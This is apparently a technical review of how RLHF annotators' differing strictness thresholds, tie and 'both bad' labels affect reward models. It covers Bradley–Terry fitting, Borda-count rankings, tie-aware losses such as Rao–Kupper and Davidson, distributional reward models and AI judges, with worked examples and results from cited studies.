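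Differences in how judges read each item can add up when a rubric has a pass mark. Suppose a response must satisfy at least four of five independent items. A judge who considers each item satisfied 90% of the time passes 92% of responses, while one who considers each satisfied 70% of the time passes 53%. Developers can instead have annotators use the checklist as a reminder and then make one overall judgement, as in *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?*. This also restores some of the discretion that a rubric removes.

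AI judges make the threshold easier to inspect and change. A developer can edit one sentence of the prompt and rescore the whole dataset, which would be very expensive with human annotators. But AI judges given the same task can differ greatly in severity, as the essay-scoring experiments showed, so the wording of the prompt alone doesn't determine how strict the labels are.

### Who should set the threshold

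All these methods bring annotators closer to a common threshold, which assumes that they should share one. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that whether they should depends on the annotators' role, and that developers rarely specify that role.

Annotators may extend the developer's judgement to cases that the developer has no time to consider. A label is then wrong if it is stricter than the one the developer would have given. Alternatively, annotators may provide evidence. If the evidence is about facts, such as whether a stated dose of medicine is correct, differences between labels are still mostly error. If it is about what a community finds offensive, the spread of opinion is part of what the developer wants to learn. Finally, annotators may have authority to decide on the public's behalf, as a kind of "mini-legislature". They might then be asked whether a response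 is so offensive that the system should not be able to produce it, and how strict to be is part of what they are asked to decide.

The best argument for the developer's standard is that someone has to be accountable. A developer that sets the threshold can't blame lenient annotators if its model gives dangerous advice. Coyne adds that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products respond, at least on matters of style. A single standard also gives the developer something to check labels against. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they generally preferred annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time.

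Critics reply that this lets a small, unrepresentative group decide what everyone else may read, and that the group may not notice what it is missing. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. An annotator following a guideline that accepts only 1957 will mark 1963, which is also defensible, as wrong.

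Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three responses to prompts on locally sensitive topics. The instructions said that there was no single correct answer and asked for personal judgement and lived experience. Three people judged the responses to each of the 107 prompts. Individual judges accepted more than one response 70% of the time and rejected all three 2% of the time. For 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so picking one winner would discard a response that most judges found acceptable. The researchers argue that apparent consensus in forced-choice data may be a product of the format, though they didn't test a forced-choice version.

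The 79% is close to what chance would produce. The participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. The figure mainly shows that the participants were lenient, or that the responses were good. Their written reasons are better evidence of considered views. For instance, some accepted a response about using Malay in a private company because it explained the tension between national identity and workplace norms.

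The study also found large differences in strictness. On average, the strictest participant accepted 1.33 of the three responses and the most lenient accepted 2.69. Those who accepted more were about as likely to agree with the majority (a correlation of −0.09), which suggests that they weren't accepting responses indiscriminately. This is weak evidence because there were only 20 participants and they judged different prompts.

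The strongest argument for leaving such differences alone comes from Coyne's account of authority, in which annotators have authority because they represent the public independently of the developer. The developer undermines that independence when it chooses annotators who agree with it, calibrates them with worked examples or overrules them. If it does these things and then says the public set the standard, it is shifting responsibility for a standard it still controls.

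This seems right about examples that teach annotators which responses to reject, but less so about examples that explain what a label means. If one annotator thinks "both are bad" means "dangerous" and another thinks it means "could be better", explaining the label doesn't settle how strict either of them should be. In practice, a single example often both explains a label and teaches annotators which responses to reject.

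Few annotators meet Coyne's conditions for authority, which are that the group is random or representative and that the developer agrees to be bound by it. The 20 or so workers who produced most of Anthropic's early data were neither elected nor sampled from the public, so their strictness is at most evidence of what some people think. Chua and colleagues say their participants don't represent Malaysia as a whole.

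Coyne recommends splitting annotation by criterion, so a developer might decide on tone itself, ask experts about facts and survey the public about offensiveness. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle the hardest cases, where the more helpful response is also the more harmful one and someone has to decide how much harm is too much. Coyne acknowledges the problem and says the same three roles apply to that decision too.

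The way a developer processes the labels determines whose threshold applies, even if the developer never considers the question. If quality is a single scale, a majority vote to accept or reject a response applies the median annotator's threshold. HelpSteer3-Preference drops every pair that any annotator calls invalid, which gives the strictest annotator a veto. HelpSteer2-Preference drops only the "invalid" labels, which leaves the decision to the annotators who were lenient enough to name a winner.

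## What a standard reward model learns from conflicting labels

The Bradley–Terry loss requires a winner and a loser for every pair. Developers who collect "both are good" and "both are bad" labels have to convert or discard them, unless they use one of the newer loss functions built for ties. Their choice affects how far apart the reward model scores the two responses, but in every case the model doesn't learn whether annotators found either response acceptable.

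### One pair and 100 annotators

Suppose 100 annotators label one pair with the four-label scheme. Forty answer "A is better", 30 answer "both are good" and 30 answer "both are bad". The developer converts these labels into wins, and A gets a share p of them. The average loss is then

L(d) = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

where d is the gap r_A − r_B. The slope of this curve is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where the predicted chance of A winning equals A's actual share of wins. That happens at d = ln(p / (1 − p)).

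| What happens to the 60 "both" labels | Wins for A and B | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| The form forces a choice and the 60 annotators flip coins | about 70 and 30 | about 0.85 |
| Each label counts as half a win for each response | 70 and 30 | 0.85 |
| The developer drops them | 40 and 0 | grows without limit |
| The developer keeps only the most common of the four labels | 1 and 0 | grows without limit |
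| The developer merges them into "tie", then keeps the most common label | a tie | 0, or the pair drops out |

The gap of 0.85 is ln(70/30), and a 70/30 split is only the average result of the coin flips. With 60 flips, A would usually win between 62 and 78 times, which gives a gap between about 0.5 and 1.3.

If A wins every comparison, the slope is σ(d) − 1, which is always negative, so a larger gap always lowers the loss. In practice, something else limits the gap, such as regularisation, which penalises large scores. With a penalty of (λ/2)(r_A² + r_B²) added to the average loss, the gap settles at about 2.1 for λ = 0.1, 3.9 for λ = 0.01 and 5.8 for λ = 0.001. The size of the gap then depends on the developer's choice of λ, and the annotators determine only which response scores higher. The result would be the same if one annotator had named A and the other 99 had answered "both".

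None of these methods records acceptability. Suppose the annotators check acceptability first, so "A is better" means that they accept A and reject B. If 40 of them still give that answer and only the mix of "both" labels changes, the number who accept each response changes a great deal, but the fitted gap doesn't:

| "Both are good" | "Both are bad" | Accept A | Accept B | Gap with half wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
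| 60 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.85 |

Most datasets have far fewer than 100 labels per pair. Sun and colleagues point out that a response usually appears in only one comparison, which is far too little data to estimate its score separately, so the reward model has to predict scores from features of the text. The example therefore applies better to 100 similar pairs with one label each. If the model can't distinguish the pairs, its best fit is a gap of 0.85 for all of them. If it memorises individual pairs, the gaps grow as they do when a developer drops ties.

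Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because developers use it to find the best one. By that standard, a gap of 0.85 between two responses' rewards is as good as a gap of 5. But the size of the gap still matters in reinforcement learning, where developers weigh the reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

### Thresholds as hidden context

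*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, their instructions and any random error in their judgement. A strictness threshold is also hidden context, because it affects the label but the reward model receives only the prompt and the response.

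Let u(a, z) be the value of response a in hidden context z. In pooled data, the chance that a beats b is the average, over all the hidden contexts, of

- 1 if u(a, z) > u(b, z)
- ½ if u(a, z) = u(b, z)
- 0 if u(a, z) < u(b, z).

For annotators who only check acceptability, u is 1 for a response they accept and 0 for one they reject. If shares s_A and s_B of the annotators accept responses A and B, A's chance of winning is ½ + (s_A − s_B)/2, the same as under the half-win rule. In the example, 70% accept A and 30% accept B, so A's chance is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

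Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average chance of beating the other responses:

BC(a) = (1/N) Σ_b P(a beats b)

Here N is the number of responses. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. The proof uses the fact that, apart from the effect of regularisation, training stops when each response's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. Predicted wins rise with the score, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score.

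When annotators only check whether a response is acceptable, the Borda count ranks responses by how many people accept them, which seems reasonable. Its ranking is less intuitive when annotators have different limits on harm. Suppose we add a refusal, R (helpfulness 1, harm 0), to the earlier responses A (helpfulness 8, harm 3) and B (helpfulness 5, harm 1). Sixty annotators tolerate harm up to 4 and rank the responses A, B, R. The other 40 tolerate harm up to 2, so they reject A and rank the responses B, R, A.

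| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against R | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| R | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer A. The fitted model predicts that B would beat A in 58% of comparisons, but B wins 40%. If the developer had left out the refusal, A would have scored higher than B. The highest-scoring response can therefore depend on which other responses are in the data.

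The Borda count averages the percentile at which each annotator would place a response. The strict annotators rank A at the bottom. They would give the same labels whether they considered A slightly too risky or completely intolerable, so the Borda count can't reflect the difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of each response from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

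Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Most labels go against mentioning the grants, though a few students would benefit enormously. Ignoring strength of feeling also has advantages, since it stops a few people with extreme views from deciding the outcome.

The fitted ranking does match the average values if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every response. Harm limits don't satisfy this condition, because they cause annotators to disagree sharply about A and hardly at all about B or R.

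The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If 21 of the 60 lenient annotators pretended to prefer the refusal over B, B's average would fall to 59.5% and A would rank first.

This analysis assumes that annotators compare every pair of responses equally often and that the reward model can assign any score to any response. With one comparison per response, the Borda count is only a rough guide to what a real reward model learns.

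### Confidence on pairs that divide annotators

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models are less confident about pairs that annotators disagree on. They trained Bradley–Terry models based on Llama 3 8B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets whose disagreements they had classified by cause. One version used only the majority label for each pair, and another treated every annotator's label as a separate training example. For pairs held out from training, the table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher.

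| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposes the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators call it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Annotators disagree on the winner | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Each response has annotators who strongly prefer it | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

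The models were almost as confident on pairs where people disagreed as on pairs where they agreed, and on MultiPref the majority-label model was slightly more confident on the disputed pairs. Using all the labels reduced confidence, as the 100-annotator example predicts, but by a similar amount on agreed and disputed pairs, so the models didn't learn which pairs divide people. A regression model trained on HelpSteer2's 1–5 ratings did little better. With majority labels, its scores for the two responses were 0.81 points apart on agreed pairs, 0.71 on disputed pairs and 0.83 on the most disputed pairs.

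The pair from the 100-annotator example would fall in the tie row, because all 60 annotators who gave "both" labels would choose MultiPref's single tie option. A conflict caused purely by strictness would therefore count as agreement in MultiPref. The models were less confident about ties than about other pairs, which suggests that they can detect close responses. However, they still gave one response in a tie a 58% to 67% chance of winning.

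Zhang and colleagues also measured how well a small gap identifies disputed pairs. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen disputed pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two publicly available reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, scored 0.49 and 0.40. Scores below 0.5 mean that the gap tends to be larger on disputed pairs.

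*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between the two responses' rewards. A gap near zero could therefore mean that everyone finds the responses equally good, or that half the annotators strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin et al., 2024) found a similar weakness with a different method. Three annotators estimated, for 150 pairs of responses, how many people out of ten would prefer each response. A reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates when the prompt had one correct answer, but only 0.57 when it had several. The researchers then had Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times, and changed the loss to require a wider gap between the two responses' rewards when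 all ten judgments agreed. This raised the correlation to 0.63 for prompts with several correct answers and barely changed it for prompts with one. The test set is small, and the annotators were guessing what other people would choose.

### Reward models that predict a range of scores

An alternative is to predict a distribution of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two versions. One predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the other assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. In the mean-and-variance version, the chance that A beats B is

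Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. This is Thurstone's law with uncorrelated errors, except that the model predicts σ separately for each response.

They tested both versions on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. When the two sets are combined, the reward model isn't given any label showing which question the worker was answering. The researchers estimated that the text could explain 89% of the variation in the mean-and-variance version's scores on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and 53% on the two combined. These estimates are rough, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes the estimates without changing any prediction. Still, a drop on the combined data is to be expected when two criteria conflict. The lower figure for harmlessness alone could reflect workers' different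 limits on harm, but ordinary inconsistency would also lower it.

A developer can be cautious by using the low end of the predicted range as a response's score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot answer harmful requests. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. The version with fixed scores did so 32% of the time when they used its average score, but 13% when they used the first percentile of its predicted distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%. Using a low percentile gives the most weight to the judgement least favourable to a response. That favours people with strict harm limits when a response is dangerous, but it could also favour people who are strict about helpfulness when a response is a refusal.

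Zhang and colleagues changed the mean-and-variance version to make use of ties and strength of preference. An annotator's label depends on the difference between the two scores, r_A − r_B:

- Between −0.5 and 0.5, the annotator calls a tie.
- From 0.5 to 1.5, the annotator slightly prefers A.
- At 1.5 or more, the annotator strongly prefers A.

The same limits with a minus sign apply to B. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted share of each label is close to the annotators' actual shares. Suppose A's mean is half a point higher than B's. With uncorrelated scores, the predicted labels depend heavily on the standard deviations:

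| Standard deviation of each score | A strongly | A slightly | Tie | B slightly | B strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 49% | 49% | 1% | under 1% |
| 1 | 24% | 26% | 26% | 16% | 8% |

A standard reward model cannot represent the difference between these two rows, which have the same average gap. With a standard deviation of 0.3, annotators disagree only about whether A's small lead is worth mentioning, but with a standard deviation of 1, almost a quarter of them prefer B.

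Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict the share of annotators who would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if both 1s and 5s are likely. These models identified disputed pairs better than chance, with little or no loss of accuracy in picking the winner:

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
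|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, as in Siththaranjan and colleagues | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, with ties and strengths | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The improvement is modest. At an AUROC of 0.65, the model still ranks a pair that annotators agreed on as more divisive than one they disagreed on about a third of the time. That might be accurate enough to choose pairs for more people to label, but not to decide automatically which labels to trust.

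These experiments also don't separate strictness from taste. General strictness cancels out of r_A − r_B, so a model trained on differences can't detect it. That model's standard deviations come from disagreements that affect one response more than the other, such as different tastes in length or different limits on harm. General strictness does affect the ratings model, but the model can't distinguish it from taste. If half the annotators give a response 2 and half give it 5, they may have different standards or they may like different things. *PEBS* (2026) makes the related point that pooling raters who use a scale differently describes an average rater who matches no actual person. In this example, the average rater would give the response 3.5.

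More elaborate distributions have the same limitation. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that can predict a distribution with several peaks, and the model does so more often where HelpSteer2's annotators disagreed. The peaks might come from strict and lenient annotators or from annotators with different tastes, and the distribution alone doesn't show which.

Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't fix the scale of a mean-and-variance model. Its zero is arbitrary, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and doubling all the means and standard deviations together changes no prediction either. They add two labels for each response, showing whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the shares of judgements above each threshold, converted to standard deviations on a normal curve, then

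σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of annotators call a response at least passable while 50% call it good. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so both the mean and the standard deviation are 1. These labels set a zero point on the quality scale, which comparisons can't do, but they don't show why the annotators differ. The shares could be the same if everyone saw a quality of exactly 1 but had different ideas of what counts as passable and good.

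In the experiments, the threshold labels came from another reward model or from two DeepSeek language models. The researchers set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of the scores, so "passable" meant better than a fixed share of the other responses. Among models trained on MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model had 71.7% accuracy on RewardBench, while those trained with threshold labels had between 78.4% and 82.1%. Some of that gain probably came from the stronger models' extra judgements, which the Bradley–Terry model didn't have.

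*Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) preserves acceptability more directly. Its model predicts what share of people would put a response in each of six categories, which combine "helpful", "neutral" or "not helpful" with "harmless" or "harmful". The training loss penalises serious errors more than mild ones. For example, if 10% of people would choose "neutral and harmless" but the model predicts they would choose "not helpful and harmless", the error adds 0.15 to the loss. If it predicts "not helpful and harmful" for them instead, the error adds 0.35.

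These predictions would show how many people reject a response, but reinforcement learning needs a single number, so the researchers average the categories using fixed values: 1 for "helpful and harmless", 0.5 for "neutral and harmless" and −1 for "not helpful and harmless". A response that everyone finds neutral therefore scores 0.5, as does one that three quarters of people find helpful and a quarter find unhelpful. The developer can inspect the disagreement before this step, but the trained model gets the same reward for both responses. A language model simulated the annotators in the training data, so the shares may not match those among real people.

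A developer could instead train several reward models and keep them separate. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes weighting the models so that the share preferring A matches the share of annotators who do. The paper proves that a fairly small set of models can come close to matching the annotators.

Without annotator identities, each model can't be assumed to represent a real group, such as the strict annotators, because many different populations fit the same data. For example, if every comparison among three responses splits 50–50, the annotators might be evenly divided between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, or between B, C, A and A, C, B. In the 100-annotator example, a set of models in which 70% ranked A higher would match the half-win data exactly, but it wouldn't show how many people found A acceptable.

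### Language models as judges of disputed pairs

Language models that act as judges can declare a tie, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether they do so when people disagree. Using a standard judging prompt from Chatbot Arena, they counted how often the judge named a winner:

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposes the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most annotators call it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
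| Annotators disagree on the winner | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Each response has annotators who strongly prefer it | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge was about as decisive on the most disputed pairs as on the pairs people agreed on. A judge asked for its own opinion may reasonably favor one response even when people disagree. But a developer who uses these verdicts to estimate public opinion will miss the disagreement.

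When people disagreed about a pair in which one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time, and declared a tie in 13% of cases. These prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where differences in harm tolerance should matter most. The judge's choices are consistent with a lenient harm limit, but it might equally have given helpfulness more weight or classified the requests as harmless. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

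When both responses refused and only one encouraged the user to seek professional help, the judge chose that one 77% of the time. It chose refusals that plainly stated a complete inability to comply only 22% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then used their ratings model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on an AI judge. By their reading, 21 involved disagreement about whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred the complying response in all 21. A developer might deliberately adopt the strictest user's harm limit, training a model to refuse whenever any user would consider an answer unsafe. That model would score lower on WildBench for following its policy. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from general tests of ability.

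*Judging with Confidence* (2025) fine-tuned language models as judges to match the spread of preferences among annotators, and their probabilities were more accurate than those from prompting alone. For the 100-annotator pair, such a judge might correctly predict that A would win 70% of forced choices, but it would need different training labels to predict that 30 of the annotators would reject both responses.

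## Reward models that use ties, rejections and annotator identity

Some loss functions use more of the information in an annotator's label than the Bradley–Terry loss does. They add a tie as a third outcome, allow outright rejection of a response, or estimate something about each annotator. A reward model needs some form of rejection to learn whether a response is acceptable, but most models that use rejections still learn a single standard for all annotators.

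### Ties as a third outcome

Davidson proposed an alternative to the Rao–Kupper model of ties in 1970. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, adapt both models to language models. If λ_A = e^(r_A) and λ_B = e^(r_B), the Rao–Kupper model is

P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + νλ_B)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λ_Aλ_B / [(λ_A + νλ_B)(λ_B + νλ_A)]

and the Davidson model is

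P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + 2t√(λ_Aλ_B))

P(tie) = 2t√(λ_Aλ_B) / (λ_A + λ_B + 2t√(λ_Aλ_B))

The Rao–Kupper parameter ν equals e^α, where α is the smallest reward difference a judge notices. A's chance of winning is σ(r_A − r_B − α), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with α subtracted from the reward difference. Davidson's t is the ratio of ties to decisive votes when two responses are equally good. Setting ν to 1 or t to 0 removes ties and gives the Bradley–Terry model.

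Chen and colleagues chose ν = 3 and t = 1, so that equally good responses tie half the time. With these values, the models predict:

| A's lead | Rao–Kupper: A, tie, B | Davidson: A, tie, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 1 | 48%, 42%, 11% | 39%, 47%, 14% |
| 3 | 87%, 11%, 2% | 67%, 30%, 3% |

In Davidson's model, adding a tie option doesn't change the odds of A winning rather than B. When A leads by 1, it wins 2.7 times as often as B, just as in the Bradley–Terry model. In the Rao–Kupper model, A wins 4.4 times as often, because B rarely looks better by a noticeable margin.

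### What ties add to reward learning and DPO

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculate the error that results when judges follow the Rao–Kupper model but the form forbids ties. They assume judges choose at random between responses they consider tied. With ν = 3 and a true lead of 1, A wins outright 48% of the time and gets half of the 42% that would have been ties, for a total of about 68%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those labels gives a gap of 0.77 instead of 1. The gap can shrink by at most ln((1 + ν²) / 2ν), which is 0.51 here.

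They correct for this by subtracting the estimated error during training, which produced modest gains over weak baselines. On the Anthropic data, a very small model's accuracy at predicting held-out labels rose from 53.3% with ordinary DPO to 60.4% with the correction. With a larger model, two AI judges preferred the corrected version in 55.8% and 53.7% of the comparisons in which they picked a winner.

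Liu, Ge and Zhu had no human tie labels for a direct test, so they asked two language models whether the responses in each Anthropic pair were "equally good". Llama 3 70B labelled 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties, while Qwen2 72B labelled 3,553, so the threshold for a tie differed considerably between the two models. The question also doesn't make clear how to label two equally bad responses.

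The model trained with a tie-aware loss beat the one trained with ordinary DPO more often as the share of tied pairs increased, and its lead was clearest when every training pair was a tie. But training on only ties should leave the tie-aware model almost unchanged. It starts as a copy of the reference model, so the gap in implicit reward between the two responses in each pair starts at zero, where the tie loss is lowest. The comparison therefore suggests that training ordinary DPO on arbitrary winners harms the model, but it doesn't show that the tie-aware model learned anything from the ties.

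Chen and colleagues tested translation and summarisation. For each source sentence, they sampled 32 translations and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered performance. Adding them with either tie-aware loss did not, and the trained model stayed closer to its starting point at the same level of performance.

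They also checked whether the translation models could tell clear pairs from tied ones. The model trained by ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone recognised 87% of clear pairs but only 33% of ties. The Rao–Kupper version, trained on both, recognised 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties. It improved on ties partly by classifying more pairs as ties.

The formulas in both studies assume that a tie means a small difference in quality. Human votes in the Chatbot Arena data partly support this. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found a median tie rate of 21.1% for closely matched models, nearly twice the overall rate. But strictness can also produce ties between responses that differ a lot. Suppose two responses have qualities 9 and 6, and an annotator requires at least 5 and checks whether each response is acceptable before comparing them. The annotator will answer "both are good". A developer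 who codes that answer as a tie trains the reward model to shrink the three-point gap towards zero.

### Ties as fractions of a win

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, keep the Bradley–Terry formula and turn each label into a number Z between 0 and 1. A win for A is 1, a tie is 0.5, and "A is slightly better" might be 0.75. The loss for a pair is

−Z log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − Z) log σ(r_B − r_A)

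With ties alone, this loss is the half-win rule from the 100-annotator example. It handles any number of grades without extra parameters, whereas the Rao–Kupper model needs another parameter for each added grade. Liu, Pan and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to capture the overall direction of people's preferences, so it doesn't need to predict how often ties occur.

Their method relies on one assumption, that the average label equals the share of people who prefer A. To make this assumption more realistic, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. The assumption can fail when annotators differ in strictness. In the earlier pair with qualities 5 and 4, every annotator considers A better, so careful forced choices would give an average of 1. When the annotators checked acceptability first, 20% chose A and 80% answered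 "both", for an average of 0.6.

In the experiments, a strong reward model supplied the true probabilities, and the researchers generated labels from them that satisfied the assumption by design. Finer labels improved accuracy on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

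Most of the gain came from adding the tie. On new pairs from the same source as the training data, the labels changed each model's result by less than half a percentage point, except that Llama gained half a point with exact probabilities.

A second experiment held the number of pairs fixed and varied the share of ties. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench was 76.6% with no ties, 75.5% when half the pairs were ties and 77.5% when three quarters were. Gemma did best when a quarter of the pairs were ties. These small, inconsistent differences are weak evidence that replacing decisive pairs with ties helps. When all the pairs were ties, both models did no better than guessing, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score.

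### Why one tie category hides acceptability

In all these methods, the probability of a tie depends only on the gap between the scores. Two responses that both score 5 tie as often as two that both score −5, so a tie label doesn't supply the zero point that the Bradley–Terry model lacks.

The earlier example with a lenient and a strict rater shows how much a single tie category can hide. Each rater accepted or rejected the two responses independently, and named a winner only if exactly one response passed. If a form merges their two "both" labels into a tie, their answers follow Davidson's formula exactly, with

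t = (e^m + e^(−m)) / 2

where m is the average quality of the two responses minus the rater's threshold. For the lenient rater, m is 1.5, so t is 2.35 and 67% of the answers are ties. For the strict rater, m is −0.5, so t is 1.13 and 50% are ties.

Changing the sign of m does not change t, so a rater whose threshold is 1.5 points below the pair's average will choose A, choose B and declare ties exactly as often as a rater whose threshold is 1.5 points above it. About 95% of the first rater's ties mean "both are good", while about 95% of the second's mean "both are bad". No amount of data from a form with one tie option could distinguish the two raters.

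The value of t also changes from pair to pair, so one tie parameter for a whole dataset should fit badly. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted two tie models to about 1.4 million Chatbot Arena votes, and with a single tie parameter both models' errors on ties exceeded 10%. Letting the parameter vary between pairs of chatbots cut the errors about a hundredfold, though some of that improvement comes automatically from adding so many parameters. Varying thresholds are one possible reason for the poor fit, but the votes aren't enough to establish the cause.

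Merging ties with "both are bad" votes discards a lot of information in practice. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of votes on pairs of chatbot answers, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so nearly half of the votes without a winner were rejections.

The overall quality of the responses can also matter when annotators do name a winner. *AIR* (2025) compared training pairs with similar score gaps but different overall scores, such as 9 against 7 and 3 against 1. Across several benchmarks, DPO did 9.35 points better with pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 than with pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. A loss that depends only on the gap can't account for this, but a developer can when selecting the data.

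One way to use both labels is to give the scale a fixed zero. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, predict how well each of 130 chatbots would do on a given prompt, and they train on Chatbot Arena votes, which include a separate "both bad" option. They imagine an extra, bad chatbot whose score is always zero:

P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + νλ_B + 1)

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + λ_A + λ_B)

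B's chance of winning has the same form as A's, and ordinary ties make up the rest. With ν = 3, two chatbots that both score 3 get "both bad" 2% of the time and an ordinary tie 48% of the time. If both score −1, "both bad" rises to 58% and ordinary ties fall to 13%. The score gap is zero in both cases, but the share of "both bad" labels now reflects the difference in quality.

The zero still depends on how strict the average voter is, and that may change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examines a rise in "both are bad" votes. After accounting for changes in prompts, models and interface, it attributes any remaining rise to the voters. If voters are becoming stricter, a score of zero represents a better answer in later data than in earlier data.

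### Letting annotators reject both responses

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, apply the same idea to a reward model for individual responses. They add an outside option to the comparison, so the annotator chooses A, B or neither. They then train on the rejections, which HelpSteer2-Preference discarded.

Their derivation comes from economists' models of consumer choice. For each response, the annotator perceives a true value plus a random error. The outside option has a value too, C(x), which is how good a response to prompt x has to be, plus an error of its own. The annotator picks whichever option has the highest total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the chance of picking an option is proportional to e raised to its value. Subtracting C(x) from every value sets the outside option to zero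 and gives

P(A) = e^(R_A) / (1 + e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

P(neither) = 1 / (1 + e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the responses' values minus C(x). This is the model of Frick and colleagues with ν = 1, which leaves no room for ordinary ties. Dividing the first line by the second and taking the logarithm gives

R_A = ln(P(A) / P(neither))

so the labels determine the score itself, and not only the gap between two scores. A positive score means that an annotator would choose the response over rejecting it more often than not, which Rho and Lee treat as acceptable.

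Suppose A scores 1 and B scores 0.5. A second annotator is stricter by 2, so for them the scores are −1 and −1.5:

| Annotator | A | B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Stricter by 2 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

The odds of A over B are about 1.65 for both annotators, and the difference in strictness affects only how often they reject both A and B.

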